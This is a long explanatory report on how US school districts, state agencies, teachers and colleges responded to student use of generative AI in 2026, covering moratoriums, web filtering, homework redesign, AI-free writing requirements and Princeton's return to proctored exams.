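The September policy page does not cover cheating, plagiarism or discipline, and it does not include the guidance on academic honesty that the district promised in March. Its most relevant passages are a warning that generative AI can make it easier for students to "bypass thinking they need to do themselves" and a plan to cover appropriate uses in the high school literacy modules.

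The discipline code didn't change in response to the moratorium either. According to New York City Public Schools' *Discipline Code* page, the district posted the 2026–27 version for comment on 4 June and adopted it after a hearing on 22 June. That was more than two months before Mamdani's announcement, and the page lists no later revision. Any case this school year therefore relies on the older rule and on officials' statements that AI use falls under it.

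Some other districts have written AI into their rules. The City School District of Albany, New York, defines academic dishonesty in its *Code of Conduct* to include plagiarism "with or without the use of artificial intelligence". This makes clear that using a chatbot doesn't excuse plagiarism, but it doesn't settle whether a student may ask one for an outline or a grammar check.

Treating AI use as plagiarism works well enough when a student hands in a whole essay written by a chatbot, but less well for partial help. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work as your own, and it isn't obvious that a student does this by asking for three possible essay topics. Teachers also can't tell from the comparison what evidence is sufficient. New York has therefore set a wide range of penalties without saying clearly which uses deserve them, so two schools could treat the same essay very differently.

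Michael Dowd, who teaches history at Midwood High School in Brooklyn, told Gothamist that he looks for words such as "tapestry" and "delve" to spot AI writing. He tried a detector but found it unreliable. Some students run copied text through software that swaps in synonyms, which has produced essays about the "Cuban Rocket Emergency" and the "Path of Tears". "It's obvious," Dowd said. "But you can't prove it." Travis Malekpour, who teaches at another school, sometimes checks work with Grammarly, which the department does not supply, so two teachers may be using different detectors.

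Samuels has promised that the department will work with schools on clearer "detection mechanisms". He could mean detection software, draft histories or conversations with students. Software would be an unusual choice for a large district, since half of the country's ten largest explicitly discourage AI detectors, according to Chalkbeat (2026).

Using an AI detector might also conflict with the city's own policy. The policy page defines AI broadly, as systems that perform tasks such as finding patterns and making predictions, and it forbids staff to use AI for "decisions about students". An AI detector fits that definition, and deciding that a student cheated is a decision about a student. Officials could reasonably reply that the teacher makes the decision and the detector only informs it, but they would need to put that distinction in writing before a parent raises the issue in an appeal.

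### The Los Angeles block

In Los Angeles, senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority and didn't tell the school board until the first meeting of its committee on AI, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. They said it was in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time. That vote set no limits on AI but created the committee to recommend some.

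The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. She and another member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the new one, but Melvoin was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board". Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to edit their speeches at the podium, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

The earlier rules allowed students aged 13 or older to use approved AI tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship and reviewing the district's responsible use policy, according to a spokesperson cited in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026). The new restriction covers district devices and applies to an estimated 378,000 students in all grades, including those who had qualified under the earlier rules. Teachers may still use AI on district devices.

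The committee next meets on 9 December 2026 and has meetings scheduled until 7 April 2027. It is to recommend a policy for the board to approve by the end of the school year. Gonez does not expect the moratorium to last forever. Administrators introduced it without a board vote, so they could presumably loosen it without one, although that would be awkward while the committee is still working.

### What a filter can and can't block

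On district Chromebooks, Los Angeles enforces its rule with Lightspeed, a web filter that blocks any site or app it categorises as an AI tool. Tablets have similar software. Filtering works well against services such as ChatGPT, which have their own websites and are easy to categorise. It works less well against AI features inside sites that students need for something else, because blocking the site would also block the parts they need.

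Many schools hand out and collect assignments through Google Classroom. In August 2026, Google made Classroom's Gemini chatbot tab, previously restricted to adults, available to students of all ages, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). Students can use the tab to make flashcards and practice quizzes from course materials, generate images, and ask for help with math and writing assignments.

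Districts can switch Gemini off, and the tab appears only where a district had already given students access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Los Angeles, whose moratorium blocks all generative AI on district devices, therefore has to keep Gemini off in Google's settings as well as filter websites. Google points out that it announced the change in June. But Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, argues that districts had too little time to vet it as they usually would, and that schools now have to manage new technology whenever the industry chooses to release it. The principal of one Ohio high school learned about the change from a news story.

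Other companies are more restrictive. Microsoft turns Copilot off by default for schools, and an administrator can turn it on only for students who are at least 13. Anthropic bars minors from using Claude. Jiang describes Gemini as the only chatbot available to school students of all ages, so a district's decision about Google's settings may matter more than its decision about any other product.

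AI summaries in search results were harder to remove. Google Search now shows students an AI-written summary of the results by default. In September, Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries. This was a weak solution because students can't easily "unsee" an answer, as Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. By early December the district had blocked the summaries, according to Kelleher (2026) in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*. This is an improvement, since a summary can answer a homework question before the student opens a source.

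A lot of AI still gets past school restrictions. Klein lists design features in Canva and PowerPoint, translation and read-aloud apps, and some of the predictive text that finishes sentences in emails. Websites that students use for research may also contain unlabeled AI-written material. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, thinks it may be impossible to turn off generative AI for an entire school. He says districts that announce a ban probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems.

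That narrower goal is achievable and covers most of what matters for cheating, since a student who lets Canva arrange the pictures on a history poster still has to learn the history. The larger gap is students' phones, which use connections the district doesn't control.

### A student with AI at home

Suppose a seventh grader in New York City or Los Angeles has to write an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire. The student can't open a chatbot on a school laptop in class, but the family computer at home has a personal ChatGPT account. There, the student first asks why the western empire collapsed, then asks for corrections to a draft, and finally gives up and has ChatGPT write the conclusion.

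In Los Angeles, the filter keeps blocking AI on a personal device if the student signs in to a district profile, according to Dale. Blume reports that, according to a district official, staff can track AI use under a district account. Students can avoid both the filter and the tracking by signing out. The district had no policy in September on what students may do with their own devices, so using ChatGPT at home doesn't break the moratorium. It could still count as cheating, depending on what the teacher or the school has said about the assignment.

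New York gives the teacher slightly more guidance. The moratorium covers software in schools and doesn't apply to the family computer either, although Samuels has asked parents to help stop children from using AI for schoolwork at home. But officials would call it plagiarism if the student handed in ChatGPT's conclusion as their own. The student's first request, for an explanation, seems more like asking a parent or reading an encyclopedia, and the corrections fall somewhere in between.

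In both cities, a teacher who receives an essay has to guess which of these things happened. District records are little help because they cover only district devices and accounts.

Under the access limits, a teacher whose students write regularly in class learns how each of them writes without AI and can notice when a homework essay is very different. That is a good reason to talk to the student, though it isn't proof, since people often write better at home with more time. This year's limits also remove an excuse that a 13-year-old could have given under the old Los Angeles rules, that the AI text in an essay came from an approved tool in class.

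### The case for the moratoriums

The parents who campaigned for these limits worried about more than cheating, which was probably a minor concern for young children. Nicki Petrossi, co-founder of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios about a parent whose five-year-old "still believes in the Tooth Fairy" but already had to interact with chatbots. Another parent called today's children "the guinea pig generation". Mamdani similarly argued that children need teachers and human connection, and have to work through hard problems on their own.

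Some evidence supports the safety worry. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Gemini often gave inappropriate answers to children who asked about subjects like emotional support. It answered a kindergartner and a high school senior in much the same way, and it tended to miss warning signs of conditions such as psychosis. These findings support keeping such a chatbot away from small children, but they have little bearing on whether a 15-year-old should use AI to practise algebra.

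Another argument for limits is that schools may find AI hard to remove if they later regret adopting it. Remapping Debate notes in its commentary that New York kept "balanced literacy", a method of teaching reading, long after it had become clear that it failed many students. By then publishers, trainers and officials had a stake in it. If adopting AI is harder to undo than delaying it, a district that is unsure should wait. I find no comparable harm in delay for a seven-year-old, who will have many more years to learn how to use a chatbot, but the argument is weaker for students about to graduate.

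A pause could also put pressure on technology companies. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, hopes the moratoriums will lead to safer products for schools. This is plausible because New York and Los Angeles are such large customers. Still, Jones would rather let schools and communities decide than set one rule for a huge district.

New York says it will also use the year to study the technology. A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators and union partners is to assess the moratorium and the pilots and publish recommendations in April 2027. But because all five pilots are in high schools, the coalition will get little local evidence about how younger children learn with AI, which is the question it most needs to answer before the moratorium expires.

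### Objections

Critics have doubted since the first blocks that schools can enforce the bans. In Education Week (2023), one interviewee compared blocking ChatGPT to "playing whack-a-mole", because another tool would soon replace it. Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells online safety services to schools, made the same comparison about Gemini in 2026. Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to ban AI because it is in everything. She is right that a partial block can still be worthwhile. If the aim is for children to practise writing without a chatbot for six hours a day, it doesn't matter very much that some of them use one in the evening, though it matters a great deal if the aim is honest homework.

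The objection about unequal access is stronger. The 2023 article noted that students without access outside school are more likely to come from families who can't afford devices or an internet connection, and the Los Angeles superintendent made the same complaint about his own district's first block. If one seventh grader has a family computer and another has only a district laptop, only the first can ask ChatGPT to explain the Roman Empire again in simpler words, or use it to cheat, because the district laptop's filter stays on at home.

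How unfair this is depends on how many students lack access and on whether AI at home helps students learn or mostly lets them avoid the work. Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, says nearly all of his students can reach Gemini on their phones, and that the important difference is "who is learning to use AI". If AI at home mostly replaces students' effort, the student with the filtered laptop may be better off, though perhaps with lower homework marks.

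Supporters of AI education also argue that the bans deprive students of skills they will need after graduation, and that school is the best place to learn them. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on New York's coalition, welcomed the high school programmes but wants students to have more than an hour a week with AI career tools. Clancy calls the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry and wants them out of schools.

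New York's compromise makes more sense for younger students than for older ones. A ten-year-old won't be looking for a job for years, and the tools will have changed a lot by then. A twelfth grader may start work or college within months, and two 45-minute modules are not much preparation for either. Los Angeles has the bigger problem because its block applies equally to both students.

### Which districts have followed

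New York has long influenced how other districts respond to AI (Education Week, 2026), but by early December they had not rushed to copy its moratorium. Many already had narrower limits. Some districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have blocked or restricted tools such as ChatGPT, while others allow approved platforms under a teacher's supervision, according to *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026).

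Boston and Philadelphia have approved particular AI products. Boston's school district offers Gemini and Google's research assistant NotebookLM to most students from seventh grade up, and blocks ChatGPT and most other AI sites on student Chromebooks. Philadelphia blocked ChatGPT in 2023 but later wrote an AI policy and approved Gemini, according to WHYY's *Ban it or use it?*. Students get a tool that the district has vetted for privacy, but this does little to prevent cheating, because an approved chatbot can also write an essay.

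Chicago came closest to following New York and Los Angeles. Before the November 2026 election for the city's first fully elected school board, the nonprofit Illinois Families for Public Schools asked candidates to sign a pledge to push for a three-year ban on AI. Koumpilova (2026) reports in *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* that the pledge went further than the limits in either of the larger districts by covering teachers as well as students. About half of the candidates had signed by early September.

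In Chicago, Daniel Anello, chief executive of the nonprofit Kids First Chicago, disagreed in a November op-ed, arguing that AI policy needed more nuance and thorough consultation with the people it would affect. Rumours then spread that the school board might try to pass the three-year ban before it left office. But Kelleher (2026) reports in *What Will Chicago's Lame-Duck School Board Tackle as It Winds Down?* that the proposal was not on the agendas for the board's final committee meetings.

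At one of those meetings, on 3 December, the district's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, made a much smaller promise, that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then block AI summaries in Google Search across the district. His office had also begun to look at other search engines. Chicago is working with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, on an AI policy to bring to the board.

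The outgoing board's last meeting is on 17 December, so a decision on the three-year ban will probably fall to the new board and its incoming president, Jessica Biggs. Altavena (2026) reports in *The fight over screens in schools has no political home — yet* that Republicans and Democrats who disagreed about most other things backed limits on AI and screens in schools during the midterm campaigns.

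## State guidance, classroom teachers and the retreat from homework

Few districts have copied the moratoriums, and even in New York City and Los Angeles the access limits don't cover homework. Most states offer teachers little guidance on what help counts as cheating, and many teachers have responded by changing the work they assign.

### What the states advise

Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, reviewed the AI guidance that the District of Columbia and at least 37 states had published for public schools. Few of the documents included concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating. They often covered academic integrity in a page or a few paragraphs, and gave more space to AI literacy and ways for teachers to save time with AI. More than a third urged schools not to rely solely on AI detectors, but many states offered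 little else beyond a list of acceptable uses. At least 13 states have passed laws on AI in education, which mostly direct agencies and districts to write their own guidance. The review is a journalist's reading of the documents, and it does not count or name those that did include concrete strategies.

Longer state guidance doesn't seem to help teachers more. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) runs to about 400 pages, but one of its four guiding principles calls for "locally determined purpose and use". Chalkbeat (2026) reported that district leaders therefore decide how schools use AI, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were used for early drafts. A short guide to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Guidance for Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Education* illustrates academic integrity with schools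 that encourage thoughtful use of AI "rather than penalizing use outright". That is reasonable, but it won't help a teacher decide what to do with an essay that a chatbot probably wrote.

The California Department of Education's *Model Policy*, an optional template for districts, treats handing in AI-generated content "without clear disclosure" as plagiarism. It lets teachers decide how students may use AI in each assignment. A detector's result can't be the only reason for a penalty. Teachers must instead rely on their own evaluation of the student's engagement, another form of assessment, and documented evidence of who wrote the work. Students and parents must be able to see how to rebut an accusation.

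The state's longer guidance adds a sample scale that a teacher can attach to an assignment. The last column below gives examples of what the teacher would still have to decide.

| Level | What the student may do | What the teacher still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI assistance | Work entirely without AI tools | Whether a grammar checker is an AI tool |
| 2. AI idea organization | Use AI to sort or clarify early ideas, cite it, and write the final work unaided | Whether a full outline is still an early idea |
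| 3. AI-supported drafting | Start from an AI draft and revise it significantly | How much revision is significant |
| 4. AI-infused creation | Include AI-generated parts after reviewing, editing and crediting them | How much of the work AI may supply |
| 5. AI as co-creator | Use AI intensively, explain why, and keep their own thinking central | How to grade the student's share |

For the seventh grader with the Roman Empire essay, asking ChatGPT why the western empire fell seems to fit level 2, and letting it write the conclusion would be acceptable at level 4 if the student said so. Corrections to a finished draft have no obvious place on the scale, although the guidance mentions revision as a stage where AI may help. Teachers also can't use the scale to determine whether a student kept to the assigned level. The California Department of Education asks districts what processes their educators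 will follow in suspected cases, but leaves districts to decide.

Some other states have gone further than general encouragement. West Virginia bans generative AI in assignments unless the student has approval, and says teachers "must be clear about when and how AI tools may be used", according to The American Prospect (2025). Ohio offers sample agreements between students and teachers. North Carolina's guidance includes a section on rethinking plagiarism that proposes red, yellow and green labels for assignments, according to Marketplace (2024).

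Justin Reich, an MIT researcher, told Chalkbeat that nobody has evidence on which policies stop cheating, and that "we're just making stuff up". That is a fair excuse for thin guidance, but a state doesn't need an experiment to decide whether a student may ask AI for an outline. A common answer would spare students from learning a different rule in every classroom.

New York is among the 13 states that have published no AI guidance, which may be one reason its largest city spent so long writing its own policy. In Manassas, Virginia, school board member Sara Brescia proposed a rule that students could use AI only with a teacher's permission and had to cite it, with penalties up to expulsion. The board voted it down in July 2026. Another member, Lisa Stevens, worried that it would add to teachers' work without giving them any way to identify AI writing.

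### What students and teachers report

Surveys show that AI use for schoolwork is common, but their estimates vary widely. *The End of Homework* (Toppo, 2026) reports that the College Board, which runs the SAT, found that 84% of high school students used AI for schoolwork in May 2025. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) puts the share of students using it for homework that same month at 48%, based on a survey for the research organisation RAND. The RAND survey covered middle school to college and asked specifically about homework, which may explain part of the gap. The trend within one survey is a better guide than any single figure. RAND's figure had risen to 62% by December 2025, in a survey of 1,214 respondents, MeriTalk SLG reported.

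How students use AI matters more for academic integrity than whether they use it. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, and 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 25% sometimes handed in an AI answer unchanged, or about one in six of all the teenagers surveyed. Another use, reported by 31% of users, was rewriting an AI answer to sound like themselves, while 45% used AI to brainstorm or get started and 43% used it to check finished work. Students could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap.

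According to eSchool News (2026), only 45% of students in the RAND survey thought that getting direct answers to homework from AI was cheating, and nearly 80% said that using it to understand an assignment was not. A survey that asks teenagers whether they cheat with AI will therefore miss some of those who get homework answers from it.

Only about a third of students in a RAND survey said their school had a schoolwide AI policy, and just 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted AI for homework, K-12 Dive reported. Common Sense Media found that 35% of teenagers did not know or understand their school's rules, and only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and shouldn't use AI for schoolwork. In SSRS (2026), a March survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, however, three-quarters said their school had discussed what they could use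 AI for. That question was broader, and an assembly or a notice from the principal might count.

For the *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), Ipsos asked 545 teachers in April and May what they had changed because of AI. Thirty-nine percent required more work by hand, and the same share required more work in class. Sixteen percent assigned less homework, and only 13% had redesigned assignments to allow or expect help from AI. The margin of error is 5 percentage points. Many of these teachers work in primary schools, where pupils write few essays at home, so the figures for high school are probably higher.

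This partly supports The EDU Ledger's claim that educators are turning away from detection. But 64% of the teachers wanted their school or district to give them free detection software, and only 7% did not. Among the 291 who had used a detector, 48% did not rely on it at all to decide whether work was a student's own, and 13% relied on it a lot. Many teachers still seem to want to catch cheating, and seem to have changed their assignments because they can't do so reliably. Paige Wyatt, a high school English teacher who spoke to Chalkbeat, paid for detectors with her own money. She wanted "real consequences" for cheating, and workshops for students and for teachers trying to detect it. She left teaching last year, in part because of AI.

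### Changing the assignment

Casey Cuny, a California English teacher with 23 years' experience, told Fortune in 2025 that teachers have to assume students will use AI on any work they take home. Teachers who agree can stop assigning take-home work, stop counting it toward grades, or change how they assign it.

Michele Naber, who teaches biology at El Toro High School in California, now has students do all their lab work in front of her and counts homework for far less of their grade, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). She also stopped offering extra credit for beach cleanups after her son showed her how easily AI could fake the photographs students used to prove they had attended. But she uses AI in some lessons, where students ask ChatGPT to describe an animal and its habitat and then check the answer against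 reliable sources.

Al Rabanera teaches math in Fullerton, California, to students who are behind on the credits they need to graduate. He no longer sends home problems that they can paste into a chatbot. In one unit, students work out how to buy a car, including the interest, the monthly payments and the effect of a credit score. He also uses poster projects and design challenges in class, and asks students to write their own word problems about things that interest them. A chatbot can calculate a car payment or write a problem about basketball, so having students work in class probably does more to prevent its use than making the topic personal. Personal topics may still give students a better reason to try.

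A simpler change is to start the homework in class. Denise Pope, a Stanford lecturer who has tracked cheating for two decades, recommends it because a teacher can see in the first ten minutes who understands the task and who is stuck. Students tell Reich that being stuck with no help available is one of the main reasons they cheat, so a teacher who spots the problem in class may keep a student from turning to ChatGPT that evening. Toppo reports that Pope also advises teachers to review old assignments and drop those that don't make students think.

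Laguna Beach Unified, another California district, has tried to make disclosure easier. Its former chief technology officer, Michael Morrison, said that under its earlier rules, teachers tried to catch cheaters and students felt guilty about any use of AI. Working with Stanford researchers, the district built AI Trust You, an add-on for Google Docs where students state how much they used AI on an assignment and for what. Surveys suggest that students generally fill it in honestly, although a student who hides AI use from a teacher may also hide it from a survey. In earlier research on 70 undergraduates, Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, found that more than half of the students his team had watched relying on AI denied it.

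### One paragraph, from instructions to grade

Ashley Kannan has taught eighth-grade US history in Oak Park, Illinois, for 30 years. He still assigns a traditional paragraph that identifies a historical figure and places that person in context. Students used to write it alone. A chatbot can now write it in seconds, and a teacher who sees only the finished paragraph has the same problem as the instructor with the 500 words on Bandura.

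Kannan kept the task but now works on it with each student in one-to-one conferences. He tries to connect it to something the student cares about, so the instructions vary slightly from student to student. One who chose Frederick Douglass, for instance, might have to explain why Douglass's escape from slavery mattered to people who read about it in the 1840s. Kannan says the writing looks different as a result.

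Students can use AI to write a draft, and Kannan sometimes then has them ask the chatbot what is weak and how to improve it. He got the idea while dealing with a student he suspected of relying on AI for most of his schoolwork. Instead of reporting the boy, Kannan asked him to run his writing back through the same chatbot and improve it. A paragraph written this way would be at about level 3 on California's scale.

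By the time a student hands in the paragraph, Kannan has heard them talk about the subject and can tell whether the text resembles what they said. Grading is the hardest step to get right, and Toppo doesn't describe how Kannan does it. If only the paragraph counts, a student who revised skilfully with ChatGPT may get a higher grade than one who wrote plainly without it. If the conference counts too, the teacher has to ask everyone comparable questions and keep notes, and a shy student may lose marks for being shy. Either choice is defensible if students know about it before the first conference.

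The method also depends on Kannan knowing his students. He was confident about the boy because they had been talking for months. A teacher with 150 students, or a substitute, would have much less basis for that confidence.

### What the changes cost

In its survey, Ipsos did not ask teachers what they had dropped to make room for more work in class, so how much they gave up is mostly guesswork, though simple arithmetic suggests it is substantial. Five-minute conferences with 25 students about a single paragraph take 125 minutes, or nearly three 45-minute lessons. A class that meets five times a week and uses one of those lessons for writing that used to be homework loses a fifth of its teaching time.

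Students may also practise less if essays move into class and nothing replaces them at home. Long work suffers most, because a lesson is long enough to draft a few paragraphs but not to read three books, change your mind and start again. John Singleton, an economist at the University of Rochester, calls assigning short take-home essays to his college students "insane these days" because he expects to get 25 AI-written ones back. But he also told Toppo that giving up traditional writing assignments would be a loss.

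Teachers could end up with more marking or less. Homework that no longer counts doesn't need a grade, and a page written in class is shorter than an essay. But 25 handwritten pages are slow to read, and holding conferences on top of written work adds more work.

Moving work into class creates a clearer problem for students who need extra time. In the Common Sense Media survey, 22% of teenagers said they had an Individualized Education Program or a 504 plan, the two main kinds of formal support plan for US students with disabilities. In a class of 25, that is five or six students. Not all of them get extra time, but a student entitled to time and a half on a 45-minute task needs about 68 minutes, which is longer than the lesson. The teacher can find another room and time, or shorten the task for that student. At home, the student could have taken the extra 23 minutes without anyone noticing.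 Writing by hand is also harder for students who normally type or dictate.

In the same survey, 44% of teenagers with a plan had set up or adjusted an AI tool to suit their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one. Ellie Rodriguez, a special education teacher in Florida, praised a student on the autism spectrum for using AI on an assignment he could not otherwise have completed, but she worries about classmates who could have managed alone. Common Sense Media warns that blanket bans could cut students like him off from useful tools.

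Virtual schools have no classroom to move the work into. Josh Kauffman, who teaches seventh-grade English at one in Alabama, has seen a large increase in AI-generated assignments. He told Michigan Public that all he can do is try to persuade students that their own writing has value, even with typos.

### The case for keeping homework

Defenders of homework point out that cheating on it was common before AI. In the latest survey by Challenge Success, the school reform project that Pope co-founded, 32.7% of nearly 30,000 high school students admitted copying someone else's homework in the past month, and 32.8% admitted using AI as an unauthorised aid. Pope thinks students are swapping one shortcut for another, and calls the worry about AI "a little bit off". Her figures show that teachers tolerated a good deal of copying without abolishing homework, but not that the two shortcuts are equally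 harmful. A student needs a willing classmate to copy from, while a chatbot is always available and can also write the essays that classmates rarely share.

Reich argues that although some assignments are bad, students spend so much time on homework that some of it must help, and they would learn less without it. His argument is most convincing for students who do the work themselves. If a third of a class cheats at least occasionally, ending homework takes practice away from the other two-thirds to stop the rest from cheating. The argument weakens as cheating spreads, and Rismanchian's research on an online math platform suggests that many students have already stopped doing the practice homework is meant to provide.

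Michael Rubin, principal of Uxbridge High School in Massachusetts, doubts that a return to pencil and paper will prepare students for workplaces that use AI (Klein, 2025, *Why Teachers Should Talk to Students Before Accusing Them of Using AI*). Joann Purcell, a math teacher and instructional coach near Chicago, notes that students found ways to cheat long before AI. She wants teachers to make students think with AI as they would with any other tool, though she doesn't use it with her own students.

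Naber's compromise, keeping homework but making it count for much less, may suit more teachers than either extreme. Reich argues that schools made homework fragile by grading completion rather than thinking. Lowering the stakes gives students less reason to cheat but also less reason to do the work, especially if they have a job or two hours of sports practice. A teacher can restore some of that incentive with a short in-class quiz on the same material afterward, which gives an advantage to students who did the homework themselves.

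Homework had already been declining for at least a decade, according to Tom Loveless, a researcher who has long studied it. He thinks AI could speed up the decline if teachers stop trusting the work students turn in, but that teachers who see a chatbot as a kind of tutor might assign more.

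## Boston University and other colleges: writing without AI as a degree requirement

Schools can cut homework or start it in class, but an English degree depends on long papers that students write alone over several weeks. In September 2026, Boston University's English Department added writing without AI to the skills its majors should learn. Other colleges now require first-year students to take a course about AI. A few colleges with honor codes have brought back exam supervisors, including Princeton, which had gone 133 years without them.

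### What the English faculty approved

A learning outcome is what students should learn or be able to do by the end of a course or degree. Boston University's *New Learning Outcomes Announced* (2026) lists five for the English major. In the third, students practise literary analysis, interpretation and research by producing writing that is "sustained, original, and generated without the assistance of AI". The others include reading literary works in full, even long ones, and learning to discuss them aloud. The department announced the vote on these outcomes on 15 September without giving a tally.

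The sentence setting out the requirement only describes what students do during the degree. It sets no test, minimum length or pass mark. This wording is softer than the news coverage suggests. *Boston University Adds AI-Free Writing Requirement for English Majors* (Agraz, 2026) describes a formal competency that majors must demonstrate, and Joseph Rezek, an associate professor in the department, called the new language an "anti-AI provision".

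It also doesn't define "assistance", so it's unclear whether a grammar checker counts. Disabled students have the most reason to want an answer. A staff member at a UK university said that its disability service encourages students with dyslexia to use Grammarly, which can now also write text for them. Some of these students, the staff member said, worry about whether they're allowed to use it. This account appears in *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report on AI and assessment by the Quality Assurance Agency, the UK's higher education standards body.

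### Proving an ability

A learning outcome requires students to show that they can do something, whereas a misconduct rule requires the university to show that a student did something wrong. Boston University also has a misconduct rule. Agraz reports that since 1 July 2026 the university's conduct code has allowed it to treat any AI use that an instructor has not expressly authorised as misconduct, with penalties ranging from a lower grade to expulsion.

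A senior who had ChatGPT write several of her papers has broken the conduct code, but she could still meet the outcome if she writes very well on her own. A classmate who has never used a chatbot could fall short without breaking any rule, because he can't sustain an argument for ten pages. With an outcome, the college also doesn't have to prove AI use after the fact, provided that somebody watches the student write or questions them about the result.

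The department has not yet explained how it will assess the outcome. One common method, scoring anonymous student papers against a rubric, would be a poor fit. At the University of Oklahoma, an assessor in the English department scored 32 final projects from its 2024–25 capstone courses against a standard writing rubric, identifying the papers only by number, according to the University of Oklahoma's *CAS* (2026). A department can use such scores to judge whether its programme is working, but they don't determine whether any particular student graduates. A good AI-written paper would also score well on a rubric for good writing, and nobody can question an anonymous student about how they wrote a paper.

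Boston University's English department has small enough classes to do better. The major consists of ten courses, and most English courses have fewer than 20 students, according to the university's *BA in English*. An instructor with 18 students could read their drafts and discuss the final paper with each student for 20 minutes. The discussions alone would take six hours. The department could require this in one advanced seminar instead of all ten courses. This would give much better evidence than a sample of anonymous papers and would also cover the outcome on oral discussion.

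Until the department settles on a method, the learning outcome will probably matter most as support for instructors who ban AI. In 2024 a Boston University task force recommended that the university "critically embrace" generative AI, but it also encouraged instructors to tie any restriction to a specific learning objective, and English instructors can now cite this outcome as that objective.

Boston University also teaches students to write with AI. Its *CASWR 250 AI Literacy for Writing* (2025) describes a course in which students combine AI with traditional methods in a creative project and then evaluate their choices. I don't think this contradicts the degree requirement, because a university can reasonably want some students to write well with AI and English majors to write well without it, as long as students know which skill each assignment is meant to develop.

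Other English departments have made the same case without changing their degree requirements. Kenyon College's *Statement on AI Use* says that asking AI to produce your writing means asking it to do your thinking. In it, the English faculty also promise not to use generative AI to prepare teaching materials or assess students. A statement like this may persuade students, and the faculty's promise makes it fairer, but students don't have to demonstrate that they can write without AI.

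### Required courses about AI

Agnes Scott College, a private women's college in Decatur, Georgia, teaches all new students about AI in a required seven-week course. Two of the weeks now cover how AI works, the ethics of using it and when the college permits it, according to Armesto's *Question of our time* (2026). A second first-year course, on careers, includes how employers use AI to screen résumés. Students also write personal statements on how they will use AI, and these must fit both their own values and the college's honor code, according to Agnes Scott College's *Universal AI*.

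In one class that Armesto watched, instructor Jessamyn Doan Ewing first asked roughly 30 first-year students why they were there. They compared flash cards, rereading and studying with music before discussing how AI might help or hurt their learning. She told Armesto that the brain learns best when it has to work hard for an answer, and that AI can "short-circuit" this.

Most of the other required courses are much shorter. Georgia Southern University makes all incoming undergraduate and graduate students complete a 60- to 90-minute online course before they start any coursework, according to the university's *AI Fundamentals*. The course has four modules with knowledge checks and carries no credit. Cornell requires first-year students to take a two-hour online course in which they draft a personal "AI policy", according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Launches AI Critical Literacy Program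 for All First-Year Undergraduate Students* (2026). Georgia Tech and Georgia Gwinnett College have added AI to computing classes they already required.

Courses like these can help students who break rules because they don't understand them. Many students are probably in this position, since only 49% of those in a 2026 UK survey said they had received support to improve their AI skills. A compulsory course also reaches people who would never volunteer for one. A UK staff member complained that only the "keen beans" come to optional AI training for staff.

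But a module won't help a student who knows the rule and has a paper due at midnight. Agnes Scott's approach seems more promising because it gives students a reason to do the work themselves, though two weeks is not long to change habits. The personal statements could also cause confusion, since a student may decide that using AI for outlines is fine and then take a course where the professor forbids it. Georgia Southern, at least, makes clear that instructors still set the rules for their own courses.

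### Princeton and Stanford bring back supervision

Since 1893 Princeton students had taken exams without a supervisor, or proctor, in the room. Each student signed a pledge not to cheat and had a duty to report anyone who did, and a student-run Honor Committee judged the cases. The faculty's rules stated, "There shall be no proctorial supervision of examinations". *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) gives the new text as "In-class exams shall be supervised by instructional staff".

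Two Princeton committees unanimously backed the return to proctored exams in April 2026. The full faculty approved it on 11 May with one vote against, and it took effect on 1 July (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). The honor code did not change because it had never mentioned supervision, and the ban on proctoring was a rule that the faculty had imposed on itself.

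Michael Gordin, the dean of the college, gave the faculty several reasons. Many students and professors believed that cheating in exams had become widespread. AI on a small device makes cheating easier and much harder for nearby students to notice. Students had also become afraid that classmates would expose or shame them on social media if they reported someone, so many reported anonymously, and the committee struggled to follow up. Partly because of AI, professors had also replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones, which increased reliance on a system that was already failing.

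Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton sociologist, said much of the demand came from students who felt they could no longer enforce the code. "AI was the breaking point," she told Inside Higher Ed, as quoted in *Princeton Introduces Proctoring, Changing Century-Old Honor Code*, a summary by AACRAO, the US registrars' association.

Students were more divided than the faculty. Gordin reported that a majority favoured proctoring or were indifferent. In the student government's survey of 806 students, 50.1% were in favour and 44.9% opposed. Some alumni were upset. Randy Evans, who graduated in 1969, wrote that the change implied that Princeton expects its students to cheat and then lie about it. Another, Peter Turchi, recalled giving open-book exams in his large engineering classes, which made hidden notes pointless. Open-book exams remove the advantage of a hidden formula, but not that of a chatbot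 that can solve the whole problem.

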